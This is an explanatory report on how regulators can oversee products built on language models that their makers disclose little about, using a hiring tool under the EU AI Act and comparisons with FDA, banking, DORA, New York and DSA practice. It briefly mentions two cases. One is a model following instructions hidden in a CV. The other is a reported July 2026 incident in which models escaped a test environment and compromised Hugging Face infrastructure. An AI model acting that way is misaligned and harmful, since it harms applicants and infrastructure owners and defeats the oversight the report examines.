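Some companies test an update by sending a random share of real users to it. Schnurr warns that for a high-risk system this might count as putting a modified version into use rather than as research. The Act exempts testing before sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 60 has separate rules for those tests, including a test plan and informed consent. The hiring firm could more safely let the new version score real CVs without showing anyone the results. No applicant would then lose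 an interview because of the test, though the firm would still have to follow data protection law.

The firm also needs a fallback in case the new version fails and the supplier is about to withdraw the old one. It could use a model from another supplier, run an open model on its own computers, or stop ranking applicants until it has solved the problem. A replacement model helps only if the firm has already tested it and covered it in the conformity assessment. Maintaining a second model adds to testing costs, but a firm whose only product depends on one supplier has a good commercial reason to pay them.

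### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a formal process for approving a range of changes to medical devices in advance. Congress created it in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for devices that use AI two years later. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to sell the device. The plan describes the intended changes and how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each one, including the test results required. It also includes an assessment of the changes' benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan together, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. It cannot use the plan for a change that falls outside the description or fails the tests.

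This suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model on new scans, because the manufacturer chooses the data, knows what it has changed and decides when to release the updated model. The hiring firm does none of these things, and it cannot describe what its supplier will change next year.

However, the firm can describe its own decision to switch. Its plan could allow a later version from the same supplier if that version takes the same inputs, gives the same kind of output and passes a fixed set of tests on fresh CVs. If the version failed, the firm would use its fallback. The plan can work if the firm hears of the new version in time and can keep using the old one while it tests. If the supplier changes the model without notice, the plan fails because the firm uses the new version on real applicants before testing it.

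Even with enough notice, tests written for the old model may miss a new kind of failure. For instance, a more capable version might follow instructions hidden in a CV that the old model ignored. The plan should therefore require the firm to look for new hazards before each switch, and it should not cover every future model. If the new model could search the web for information about applicants, the firm would need a new assessment even if the model passed all the old tests.

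An EU hiring firm would also have no equivalent of the FDA's review, so it would be approving its own later changes. An official can still check whether the plan has any effect by asking which versions the firm tested and whether it ever rejected one. If every version passed, the official should check whether the thresholds were strict enough for a version to fail.

### Monitoring and logs after the switch

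Article 72 requires the provider to follow a written monitoring plan and to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Under the amended text from the Future of Life Institute, the Commission must publish guidance on this plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for hiring tools begin. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* describes the template as voluntary.

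The hiring firm already has useful data, because applicants with unusual CVs check the facts the tool extracts. With 50 clients, about 8,300 such applicants use the tool each month. In the firm's test, their corrections reduced the error rate from 2% to 0.7%, which would mean about 108 corrected CVs a month. If that number doubled after a switch, the firm would notice within weeks. Monitoring bias is harder because clients hold the records of who got an interview, so the firm should agree with them in advance on what they will share.

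Under Article 12, a high-risk system must automatically record events that help to identify risks and substantial modifications. Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The hiring firm can record each CV, prompt and score, the time, and the name of the model version it requested. It normally has no record of whether the supplier sent the request to different hardware, changed a safety filter or had a technical fault that day. Schnurr notes in his paper on information sharing that a cloud company offering the model may add tools of its own. If the firm rents the model this way, the cloud company may also hold part of the record.

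The firm may be unable to explain an error if the supplier has deleted its records. Suppose the supplier deletes them after 30 days, and a nurse complains in June about a rejection in March. The firm can show what it sent and what came back. It can also send the same CV again, but if the answer differs, the firm cannot tell whether the model has changed or its answers vary at random. The firm should store the identification number the supplier gives each request, and its contract should require the supplier to preserve the matching records when the firm reports a problem. The firm should also keep its own test results and version records for much longer than six months, since these contain less personal data than the CVs.

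### Reporting serious incidents

Providers must report serious incidents to the authority of the member state where they occurred. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, this duty applies from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III. The EU AI Act's *Article 73* sets the following limits, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

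| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement", broadly a breach that harms people in several member states | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights | 15 days |

Unlawful discrimination by the hiring tool could count as a breach of fundamental rights law, and the two-day reporting limit might apply if the tool had harmed applicants in several countries. But discrimination rarely has an obvious date. The firm may notice in a quarterly review that applicants with career gaps are shortlisted for interviews less than half as often as others, and then need weeks to find out why. It must report as soon as it finds a reasonable likelihood that the tool caused the harm, and it may send an incomplete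 report first. Because the time limit depends on when the firm becomes aware of the problem, a firm that monitored little could postpone its duty to report. An official should therefore examine the monitoring plan whenever a firm with many clients reports nothing.

After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule does not bind the model supplier, which might update or retire the model during the investigation. The provider should ask the supplier at once to keep the version available, and the official should support that request, because the best evidence of what went wrong could otherwise be lost.

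The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days, and national authorities must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the European Commission invited comments on the draft guidance until November 2025, but it does not appear to have published a final version.

### When many products share one flawed model

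Suppose 40 hiring tools from different firms use the same model, and each firm normally receives about one complaint a quarter about a foreign diploma. After an update to the model, the average rises to two. A firm that receives two complaints has little reason to worry, because this would happen by chance about one time in four even without a new fault. Only someone who combines the figures from all 40 firms would see that complaints have risen from about 40 to 80, which is far too large an increase to be chance.

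The Commission is well placed to link incident reports, since national authorities must send it theirs. But reports can be linked only if they identify the model, its exact version and any cloud company involved, so authorities should always ask for these details. They would also have to combine reports made through different channels. Under the 2026 amendment, providers that the AI Office supervises report to the Office directly. Makers of medical devices report only breaches of fundamental rights law under Article 73, so a death linked to the same model would reach the authorities under medical device law. Most complaints about diplomas would not count as serious incidents, so authorities would also have to ask firms for their complaint figures to spot the pattern.

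Once a pattern appears, other providers need a warning. The EU database of high-risk systems is little help because its entries do not have to name the underlying model. The supplier knows its direct customers, and cloud companies know theirs, so the AI Office could ask them to pass the warning on. Without revealing trade secrets, it could name the model version, describe the error and include a short test for each provider to run. It should also explain that some products may be unaffected, since a different prompt may avoid the fault. An early warning may sometimes prove wrong, but running a few hundred CVs through a tool is a much smaller burden than months of unfair rejections.

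Correcting the model would help every product at once, but the Office's power to demand this is uncertain. Suppliers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the Office under separate rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI told European regulators about the July 2026 incident in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. It argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. A model that misreads diplomas is a much less dramatic problem, and its supplier may not have broken any rule by releasing it.

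The Office has a firmer basis for demanding disclosure, because suppliers must keep their documentation for system providers up to date, including its description of the model's limitations. Once the Office has confirmed a fault and told the supplier, the supplier could hardly leave it out of that documentation. Meanwhile, national authorities can order the affected firms to add safeguards or stop using the tool for certain applicants.

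If the supplier does correct the model, every product built on it changes again. A correction that helps nurses with Romanian diplomas might change other applicants' scores or, as in the hospital, disrupt a system that depends on the old output. Unless the fault is urgent, the supplier should release the correction as a new version and keep the old one available while customers test the new one.

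## How do other regulators handle components whose makers disclose little?

Medical device manufacturers have long built products on operating systems without knowing how the systems' developers wrote or tested the code. Banks use credit models whose vendors keep the formulas secret. Regulators in both industries faced the hiring firm's problem long before anyone built products on language models. They have tried four solutions, which differ mainly in who examines the supplier's information.

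| Solution | Where regulators use it | Who examines what the supplier keeps secret? |
|---|---|---|
| Add safeguards, or restrict what the component does | Medical software | Nobody, unless the supplier agrees |
| Disclose to the regulator only | Medicines and medical devices | The regulator |
| Validate the model from its results | Banking | Nobody, unless the vendor agrees |
| Supervise the supplier | Technology companies that serve the financial sector | A financial supervisor |

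### Assuming that the component will fail

Medical software developers call such a component SOUP, short for "software of unknown provenance". The term comes from IEC 62304, an international standard for developing and maintaining medical software. It covers generally available software that was not made for medical devices, and older software without adequate development records. A rented language model fits the first description.

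The manufacturer first classifies the software by how badly a failure could hurt someone. Broadly, software is Class C if a failure could kill or seriously injure a person, Class B if it could cause only lesser injuries, and Class A if it poses no unacceptable risk. For this step the manufacturer must assume that the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate how often an unknown fault will appear. Only safeguards outside the software, such as a valve that limits how fast a pump delivers a drug, can lower the class.

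In Classes B and C, the manufacturer then takes these steps for each SOUP component:

1. It writes down what the component must do, and how well.
2. It specifies the hardware and other software that the component needs.
3. It reads the supplier's published list of known faults and judges whether any of them could cause harm in this device.
4. It records the component's name, maker and exact version.
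5. It repeats the risk analysis when the component changes.

The FDA takes a similar approach in guidance that dates back to 1999. The current version, *Off-The-Shelf Software Use in Medical Devices* (2023), holds the device maker responsible for the device even though the maker gives up control over how the supplier develops the component. The maker should test the device with every component version it allows customers to use. Ideally, the device checks at start-up that it has loaded the right version. If it hasn't, it warns the operator and shuts down safely.

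The FDA recommends more evidence if a failure could probably kill or seriously injure someone. The device maker should then show that the supplier's development methods were good enough for this use, for example by reviewing the supplier's design and test records. It should also plan for when the supplier changes the component or stops supporting it.

Many suppliers would refuse such a review, but the guidance does not rule out their software for that reason alone. The software "may not be appropriate" if the device maker cannot provide this assurance and the risk that remains after its own safeguards is unacceptable. Suppose a company wants to use a language model in an app for people with diabetes, and the supplier will not explain how it trained or tested the model. If the model alone decides the insulin dose, one bad answer could put a patient in hospital, so the company probably cannot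 use it. If an ordinary program calculates the dose within limits a doctor has set, and the model only talks to the patient, the remaining risk may be acceptable even though the supplier has disclosed nothing more.

This would be a sensible rule for hiring tools too, because it makes the supplier's secrecy matter most where the firm's own safeguards are weak. But some of the steps work less well for a general-purpose model. An operating system's known faults are specific errors that an engineer can describe and often repair, whereas a language model's weaknesses are mostly tendencies, such as underrating foreign diplomas, that the supplier may not have looked for. The FDA noted in a 2024 paper on generative AI that the supplier may not fully know its training data either. The start-up check is also harder, because a company that rents a model receives only a version name.

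Restricting the model's role works best when the important decision follows a formula. An insulin dose can be calculated with one, but there is no accepted formula for which of two nurses is better suited to a job. The hiring firm could use ordinary code to check licences and count years of experience, but its clients pay it to compare candidates. Assuming that the model is certain to fail is useful for deciding which safeguards to build, but the firm should not use that assumption in place of measured error rates, because it would hide the difference between a tool that misreads 0.5% of unusual CVs and one that misreads 2%.

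### Medical products that regulators have let through

Regulators have authorised few medical products built on large language models. The clearest American case is UpDoc, an app that guides adults with type 2 diabetes through changes to their insulin. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, the company calls it the first FDA-cleared software with language models that talk to patients. By then, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use some form of AI.

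UpDoc is built much like the safer version of the diabetes app above. A language model handles the conversation, by voice or text, while a fixed algorithm calculates doses under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The model can still cause harm by recording a reading incorrectly. If a patient says her blood sugar was 115 and the model records 150, the algorithm will calculate a dose for 150. UpDoc can also connect to a glucose monitor by Bluetooth, according to a summary of the clearance by Innolitics, a consultancy for device makers. Taking the reading directly from the monitor would avoid this mistake.

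The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later in Class II, its category for moderate risk. The review followed the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. UpDoc belongs to the same product category as drug dose calculators, under a regulation written for lung function calculators. The FDA also cleared a predetermined change control plan for the app.

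Little of this attracted attention until the company announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). The public evidence consists mainly of the clearance letter, a summary of the FDA's decision and an earlier clinical trial. UpDoc's founders led that trial at Stanford before they started the company, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Clears First LLM as a Medical Device*. They published it in December 2023. The trial supports the idea of adjusting insulin through conversation, but it cannot show how often the language model in the 2025 product misunderstands a patient.

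In Europe, the best-known example is Prof. Valmed, a German product that answers doctors' questions from a collection of vetted medical documents. It received its European certificate in 2025 in Class IIb, the second-highest risk class for medical devices, so a notified body had to assess it. Outsiders can learn less about that assessment than about UpDoc's. EU law requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and for devices in the highest class, so a hospital that wants to see the clinical evidence must ask the manufacturer.

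UpDoc and Prof. Valmed both show that a company can get a language model through a medical assessment without owning the model or knowing everything about it. They are weaker evidence about models that make the decision themselves, because UpDoc's model does not choose the dose and Prof. Valmed gives its answers to doctors, who can check them.

The FDA is considering how to assess products that rely more heavily on the model. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes in detail. The FDA's paper ranks each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash would rank low and advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high, although both only provide information. Adding "talk to your doctor" would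 not lower the rank. Regulators should be equally sceptical of the hiring firm's reminder that recruiters make the final decision.

The FDA would want the finished product tested as patients or doctors will use it, rather than the model alone. The company would first run standardised tests, for example of whether the product recognises emergencies, stays within its purpose, calculates doses correctly and treats different groups equally well. The markers, whether people or a language model, would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. The product would then be tested in real or realistic use, possibly through "shadow deployment", in which it processes real cases while its answers stay hidden from the people providing care. For higher risks, the company might need to run a clinical trial.

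The paper also asks whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale captures only one version of a model at one moment. The consultancy helps companies build and clear such devices, so it would benefit if bringing them to market cost less. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them. The case for caution is stronger when the device maker does not control the model, because the device maker may be unable to undo a bad update.

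Groups representing hospitals and doctors have lobbied the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argue that the makers are best placed to evaluate the tools. This is a good reason not to leave evaluation to each hospital, but a device company that uses another company's model may also be poorly placed to evaluate that part of its product.

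### Telling only the regulator

A manufacturer of gel capsules may not want to tell drug companies what its capsules contain or how it makes them. The FDA still needs to know before it can approve a drug that uses them. Morrison Foerster's *4 Questions About the FDA's Approach to Generative AI* (2026) uses this example to explain master files, which work as follows for drugs:

1. The capsule maker deposits the confidential information with the FDA.
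2. It gives a drug company a letter of authorisation, which the drug company includes in its own application.
3. The FDA reads the file as part of its review of that application. It does not approve the file by itself.
4. If the FDA finds a problem, it sends the details to the capsule maker and tells the drug company only that the file is deficient.
5. If the capsule maker later changes the information in the file, it must notify the companies that rely on it.

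Medical devices have their own master files, and the FDA's guidance already suggests them for software suppliers that want to keep their development methods secret. The discussion paper proposes using them for "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a file could contain:

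- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- results on health benchmarks and for different groups of people
- its safety guardrails
- commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available

The AI Act does not automatically entitle the hiring firm to several of these items, including the results for different groups. If the supplier's answers had been on file in Europe, the official investigating the nurse's complaint could have consulted them at once instead of waiting a month for the AI Office. Regulators could also use the same file for every product built on that model.

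The proposal is at an early stage. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* says it is neither guidance nor a change of policy, and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice.

Taking part would be voluntary, and the FDA recognises that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose". A file helps a capsule maker sell to drug companies, its main customers, but medical devices may be a tiny part of a large model supplier's business. Innolitics thinks a file could help a supplier stand out from its competitors, which seems plausible for smaller suppliers that specialise in health care. The FDA might need to offer the largest suppliers a stronger incentive, such as asking for less testing of devices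 whose model has a good file.

A model also differs from a capsule in ways that make a file less informative. The capsule's recipe may stay the same for years, while a supplier may release several versions of a model in one year, so each file would have to name the version it describes. A capsule behaves in much the same way in many different drugs, but a model's outputs can be fair with one prompt and unfair with another, so no file could show that a particular product is safe. Hall Render notes that a file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to prove that its own product works.

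The largest drawback is that the company designing the product cannot read the file, so it learns nothing from it. European medicines regulators reduce this problem by dividing the master file for a drug's active substance in two. The drug company receives one part, which must contain enough information for it to take responsibility for the substance's quality. Only the authorities see the other, restricted part. The AI Act divides documentation about models in a similar way. However, a medicines authority reads both parts before the drug goes on sale, while for a hiring tool built on a model, nobody outside the two companies involved has to read either part.

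### Validating a model the vendor will not explain

Banks buy models that predict, for example, who will repay a loan. From 2011, under guidance known as SR 11-7, American supervisors expected banks to hold these models to the same principles as models they built themselves. A bank was supposed to ask the vendor for evidence of how it had developed and tested the model. If the vendor kept the code secret, the bank could rely more on comparisons with other models and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time and watching the result. The bank was also supposed to plan for the vendor withdrawing the product.

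Supervisors replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, still expects banks to validate vendor models even if they never see the code, data or method. Sound practice includes understanding the model's design and development data, and comparing its predictions with what later happens. But the new guidance no longer recommends planning for the loss of a vendor. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank that ignores it will not face "supervisory criticism" for that reason alone, although supervisors can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew their 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models.

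The new guidance does not cover generative AI. A footnote calls generative and agentic models "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls under its general risk management. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, objects that bankers must now sort out many of the concerns themselves. The consultancy Protiviti reports that the agencies have promised to request information on AI models. Until they issue further guidance, American banks have detailed federal advice for validating a conventional credit model but not for a language model that does the same job.

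Since May 2024, the United Kingdom's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied a supervisory statement on model risk, SS1/23, to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. The statement's definition of a model includes methods with non-numerical inputs and outputs, so it can cover a language model that grades loan applications. Under the statement, a bank that uses a vendor's model should satisfy itself that the vendor has validated the model to the bank's own standards, check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and monitor the model using the bank's own results.

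A bank can learn a lot about a vendor's model without the vendor's help by comparing the model's predictions with results. Suppose the model predicts that 300 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 450 do. If the defaults were independent, chance would usually move the total by no more than about 35 in either direction. So either the model was too optimistic, or something such as a recession affected many borrowers at once. To investigate, the bank can check whether another model made the same mistake on the same loans.

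However, a bank never finds out whether the people it rejected would have repaid. This gap is much larger for the hiring tool. A client that interviews 500 of 10,000 applicants may later learn how well the people it hired perform, but it learns nothing about the other 9,500. A tool that overlooks good candidates could therefore look accurate for years. The client could find out by interviewing 50 of the rejected applicants at random. If ten of them were as good as those on the shortlist, the tool would probably have missed between 1,100 and 3,100 equally good applicants. The client had only 500 interviews to offer, so some of them would have missed out anyway, but it could then check whether the tool missed one group more often than others.

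The British conditions are difficult to meet with a general-purpose model. The vendor of a credit model can state which loans it used, and the bank can compare those borrowers with its own. For a model trained on a large part of the web, it is unclear what "relevant" data would mean for a loan decision. A bank also cannot easily satisfy itself about validation that the supplier keeps secret, so it has to rely more on its own tests or limit its use of the model.

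Large banks can also get independent criticism of their models more easily than the hiring firm can. SR 26-2 recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism of each model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to force changes. A large bank can employ a separate team for this. In a firm with three engineers, the person who wrote the prompt may also be the only one able to judge it.

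### Supervising the supplier directly

If hundreds of banks depend on the same cloud company, it makes little sense for each of them to inspect it separately. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, lets financial supervisors examine such companies themselves:

1. Banks, insurers and other financial companies keep a register of their contracts for technology services and send it to their supervisors.
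2. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities use the registers to identify suppliers that many institutions rely on and could not easily replace.
3. One of the three becomes the supplier's "lead overseer". It can demand information, investigate and inspect the supplier's premises.
4. The overseer makes recommendations. The supplier has 60 days to say whether it will follow them, or to explain why not.
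5. If the supplier leaves a serious risk unaddressed, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make financial companies suspend or end their use of the service.

A supplier that withholds information risks a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for at most six months. For a supplier with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be about €274,000 a day, or about €50 million in total. The supplier does not face this penalty for rejecting a recommendation alone, so the overseer's strongest threat is that the supplier's customers may have to stop using its services.

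The first list of critical suppliers, from November 2025, contains 19 companies. It includes the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Many companies rent language models through those cloud businesses, so the overseers can already examine part of the service. They could ask how a cloud company tests updates, warns its customers and recovers from a breakdown.

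The United Kingdom has had similar rules since January 2025, but the Treasury decides which suppliers count as critical. UK financial regulators can then make binding rules for those suppliers and give them orders, while an EU overseer mainly makes recommendations. The Treasury had still not named any suppliers by January 2026, when the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the delay and urged it to designate the AI and cloud companies on which the financial sector most depends.

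If regulators supervised model suppliers directly, thousands of small firms would not each have to question the same supplier. DORA's registers would also be worth copying because they must include important subcontractors. They could show that a bank's credit scorer depends on a language model from its vendor's subcontractor, whereas entries in the EU database of high-risk AI systems do not have to name the underlying model. But financial overseers look mainly for threats to the continuity of a service, such as breakdowns and cyberattacks, so they could miss a model that runs without interruption but consistently underrates foreign diplomas.

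To address this for general-purpose models, overseers would need a mandate to examine accuracy and bias, and staff who could test for them. The AI Office has some of that expertise, but it can evaluate a model only over suspected breaches of the model rules or systemic risks. DORA allows a supplier to be inspected because many institutions depend on it, even if no one suspects a breach. A similar approach for models would let supervisors check the few models behind most products for ordinary faults before complaints arrive.

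### What South Korea and Colorado require developers to pass on

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. For "high-impact" uses, such as hiring and loan decisions, companies must manage risks, provide human oversight and keep records. As far as technically possible, they must also be able to explain the system's results and give an overview of its training data. The Act distinguishes companies that develop AI from those that build services on it, but does not specify in detail which documents developers must give service providers.

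If a company uses a finished system without significantly changing its functions, the implementing decree appears to count the developer's compliance as the company's own. This suits a company that resells a complete hiring tool. It would do little for the hiring firm, which turns a general model into a hiring tool, because the model's supplier may never have assessed the model for that purpose.

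Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never applied it. Lawmakers postponed it to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law on automated decisions, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the new law, developers will have to tell the companies that use their systems about intended uses, the kinds of training data, known limitations and how people should review the results. They will also have to report important updates.

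The hiring firm would like its supplier to have duties like these, but they apply most clearly to the firm itself, because it develops a tool for deciding who gets a job. It is less certain that they apply to a company that offers a general-purpose model. If they do not, the firm will have to describe the model's training data and limitations to employers in Colorado without a matching right to get that information from its supplier.

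## Do supervisors in practice find bad risk assessments?

Nobody knows yet how many bad risk assessments supervisors will find under the AI Act, because its duties for hiring tools don't begin until December 2027. Supervisors enforcing laws with similar duties have had mixed results. In New York City, the agency that enforces a law on hiring tools missed most of the problems that state auditors later reported at the same companies. The European Commission fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment, using evidence from testers who had bought products on the site.

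### New York's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has barred employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about their use of the tools, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

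The audits compare groups by their "impact ratio". *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.40 divided by 0.50, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

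For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023 as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with vacancies in New York, 14 had published an audit.

These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool influences decisions enough to fall under the law, and does not have to report that judgment. An employer without a published audit may use no such tool, may have decided that the law does not apply, or may be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that replied when they made contact, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

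The published results looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8, but employers had a reason to publish selectively. Publishing a bad audit could help rejected applicants sue, while the fine for hiding it is at most $1,500 a day. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Gerchick and colleagues later collected all the audits they could find, 116 by November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many audits lacked data on applicants' sex or race, which can change the result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the women's rate is 0.9 times the men's. Another 60 applicants don't state their sex, and the tool advances ten of them. If all 60 are women, the tool advances 55 of 160 women, or 34%, and the ratio falls to 0.69. Some audits used "test data" instead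 of an employer's own records. Others combined data in ways that outsiders could not follow, and a good average across several employers can hide a bad result at one of them.

### One problem or seventeen

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law during the law's first two years. The city's agency had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

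If all 17 were real violations and included the one the agency had found, the agency had detected about 6% of them. The true share may be higher, because the agency has not fully investigated the Comptroller's findings. However, both reviews covered only companies that researchers and campaigners had already identified as having published an audit, so neither could reveal violations by employers that had published nothing.

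The agency's staff did not ask the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help, though they could have, and did not use the agency's own workbook for such reviews. The Comptroller blamed these omissions for the agency's inadequate reviews. A European authority could make the same mistake if it had access to experts but let officials decide case by case whether to consult them.

The agency also relied mainly on complaints. It received two in two years, according to a vendor's blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Even if every call reached the agency, most cases would go unreported, because rejected applicants seldom know that a tool ranked them, let alone how it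 ranked others.

In its reply, the agency cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, which is weak reassurance because it had seldom looked for any. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including regular technical advice and demonstrations of the tools. But it refused to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. The European Commission likewise expects complaints to make "an essential contribution" to enforcing the AI Act.

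New York's auditors also faced a problem similar to the hiring firm's. Most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that usually neither the employer nor its auditor has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the city's rules don't specify how an auditor gets access to the algorithm or what evidence the auditor should collect.

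### What was wrong with Temu's assessment

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, these services must assess "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal goods, harm to children and effects on fundamental rights. They must also reduce those risks and pay an outside auditor to check whether they comply. The Commission supervises compliance itself.

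The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment:

- It relied on general information about online shopping instead of specific evidence about Temu.
- It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.
- It did not properly assess how the site's recommendations and its promotions by influencers could spread such products.

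The Commission could have found the first and third faults by reading the assessment carefully. But it needed its own evidence to show that Temu had underestimated the risk. An independent testing organisation bought products on the Commission's behalf. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also supplied data showing that many of the products they had checked broke EU rules.

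Temu called the fine disproportionate and said it concerned the company's first DSA assessment, which no longer reflected its systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. A first attempt may deserve some leniency, but that does not excuse an assessment without evidence about the company's own site. The Commission had also considered an interim report from 2025.

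The case was slow, with 19 months between the Commission opening proceedings in October 2024 and reaching its decision. A hiring tool with 50 clients, each receiving 10,000 applicants a year, would process nearly 800,000 applicants in that time. On 26 October 2026 the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct its risk assessment. Temu promised a risk analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics" of whether its measures work, and it has four months to produce an interim assessment (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)).

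Three weeks later the Commission issued preliminary findings that Temu's measures against illegal products were also inadequate. Temu asked sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often did not check the reports it received, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritize them in physical checks. The company can still respond before the Commission decides.

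The Commission has also criticised the assessments of companies whose products are mainly software. In November 2026 it reached the preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its "For You" feed can lead users from one video about sadness or body image to many more (Isola, *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, 2026). On 3 December it issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had identified this risk, but it stayed largely the same through the company's first four annual reports. An official could similarly compare successive versions of a hiring firm's risk register. If the same serious risk appears every year with the same measures and no improvement, the measures are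 probably not working.

### The quality of yearly reports and outside audits

Platforms publish versions of their DSA assessments, so researchers can review them. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law examined three years of assessments from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X. It reported some progress but also vague descriptions of risks, missing or irrelevant data, and claims without evidence (*Five lessons from three years of risk assessments*, EDRi, 2026). Many of the reports are more than 100 pages long, so length does not show that an assessment is sound.

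Bad risk assessments are hard to identify partly because the law does not prescribe a method. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) looked at reports from eight platforms and found that each company used its own approach. This makes it hard to compare platforms or to say that one has fallen below a common standard. The AI Act's risk management standard could help providers of high-risk systems avoid this problem, but the draft lets them set their own limits on acceptable risk.

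The outside audits have added less than lawmakers might have hoped. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviewed all 19 first-round audits. On the duties to assess and reduce risks, auditors mostly checked whether a company had a documented process and linked each risk to a measure. Only X's auditor, FTI Consulting, reached negative conclusions. The auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok gave no opinion on these duties because the Commission was already investigating the companies. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million and issued preliminary findings against the other three platforms.

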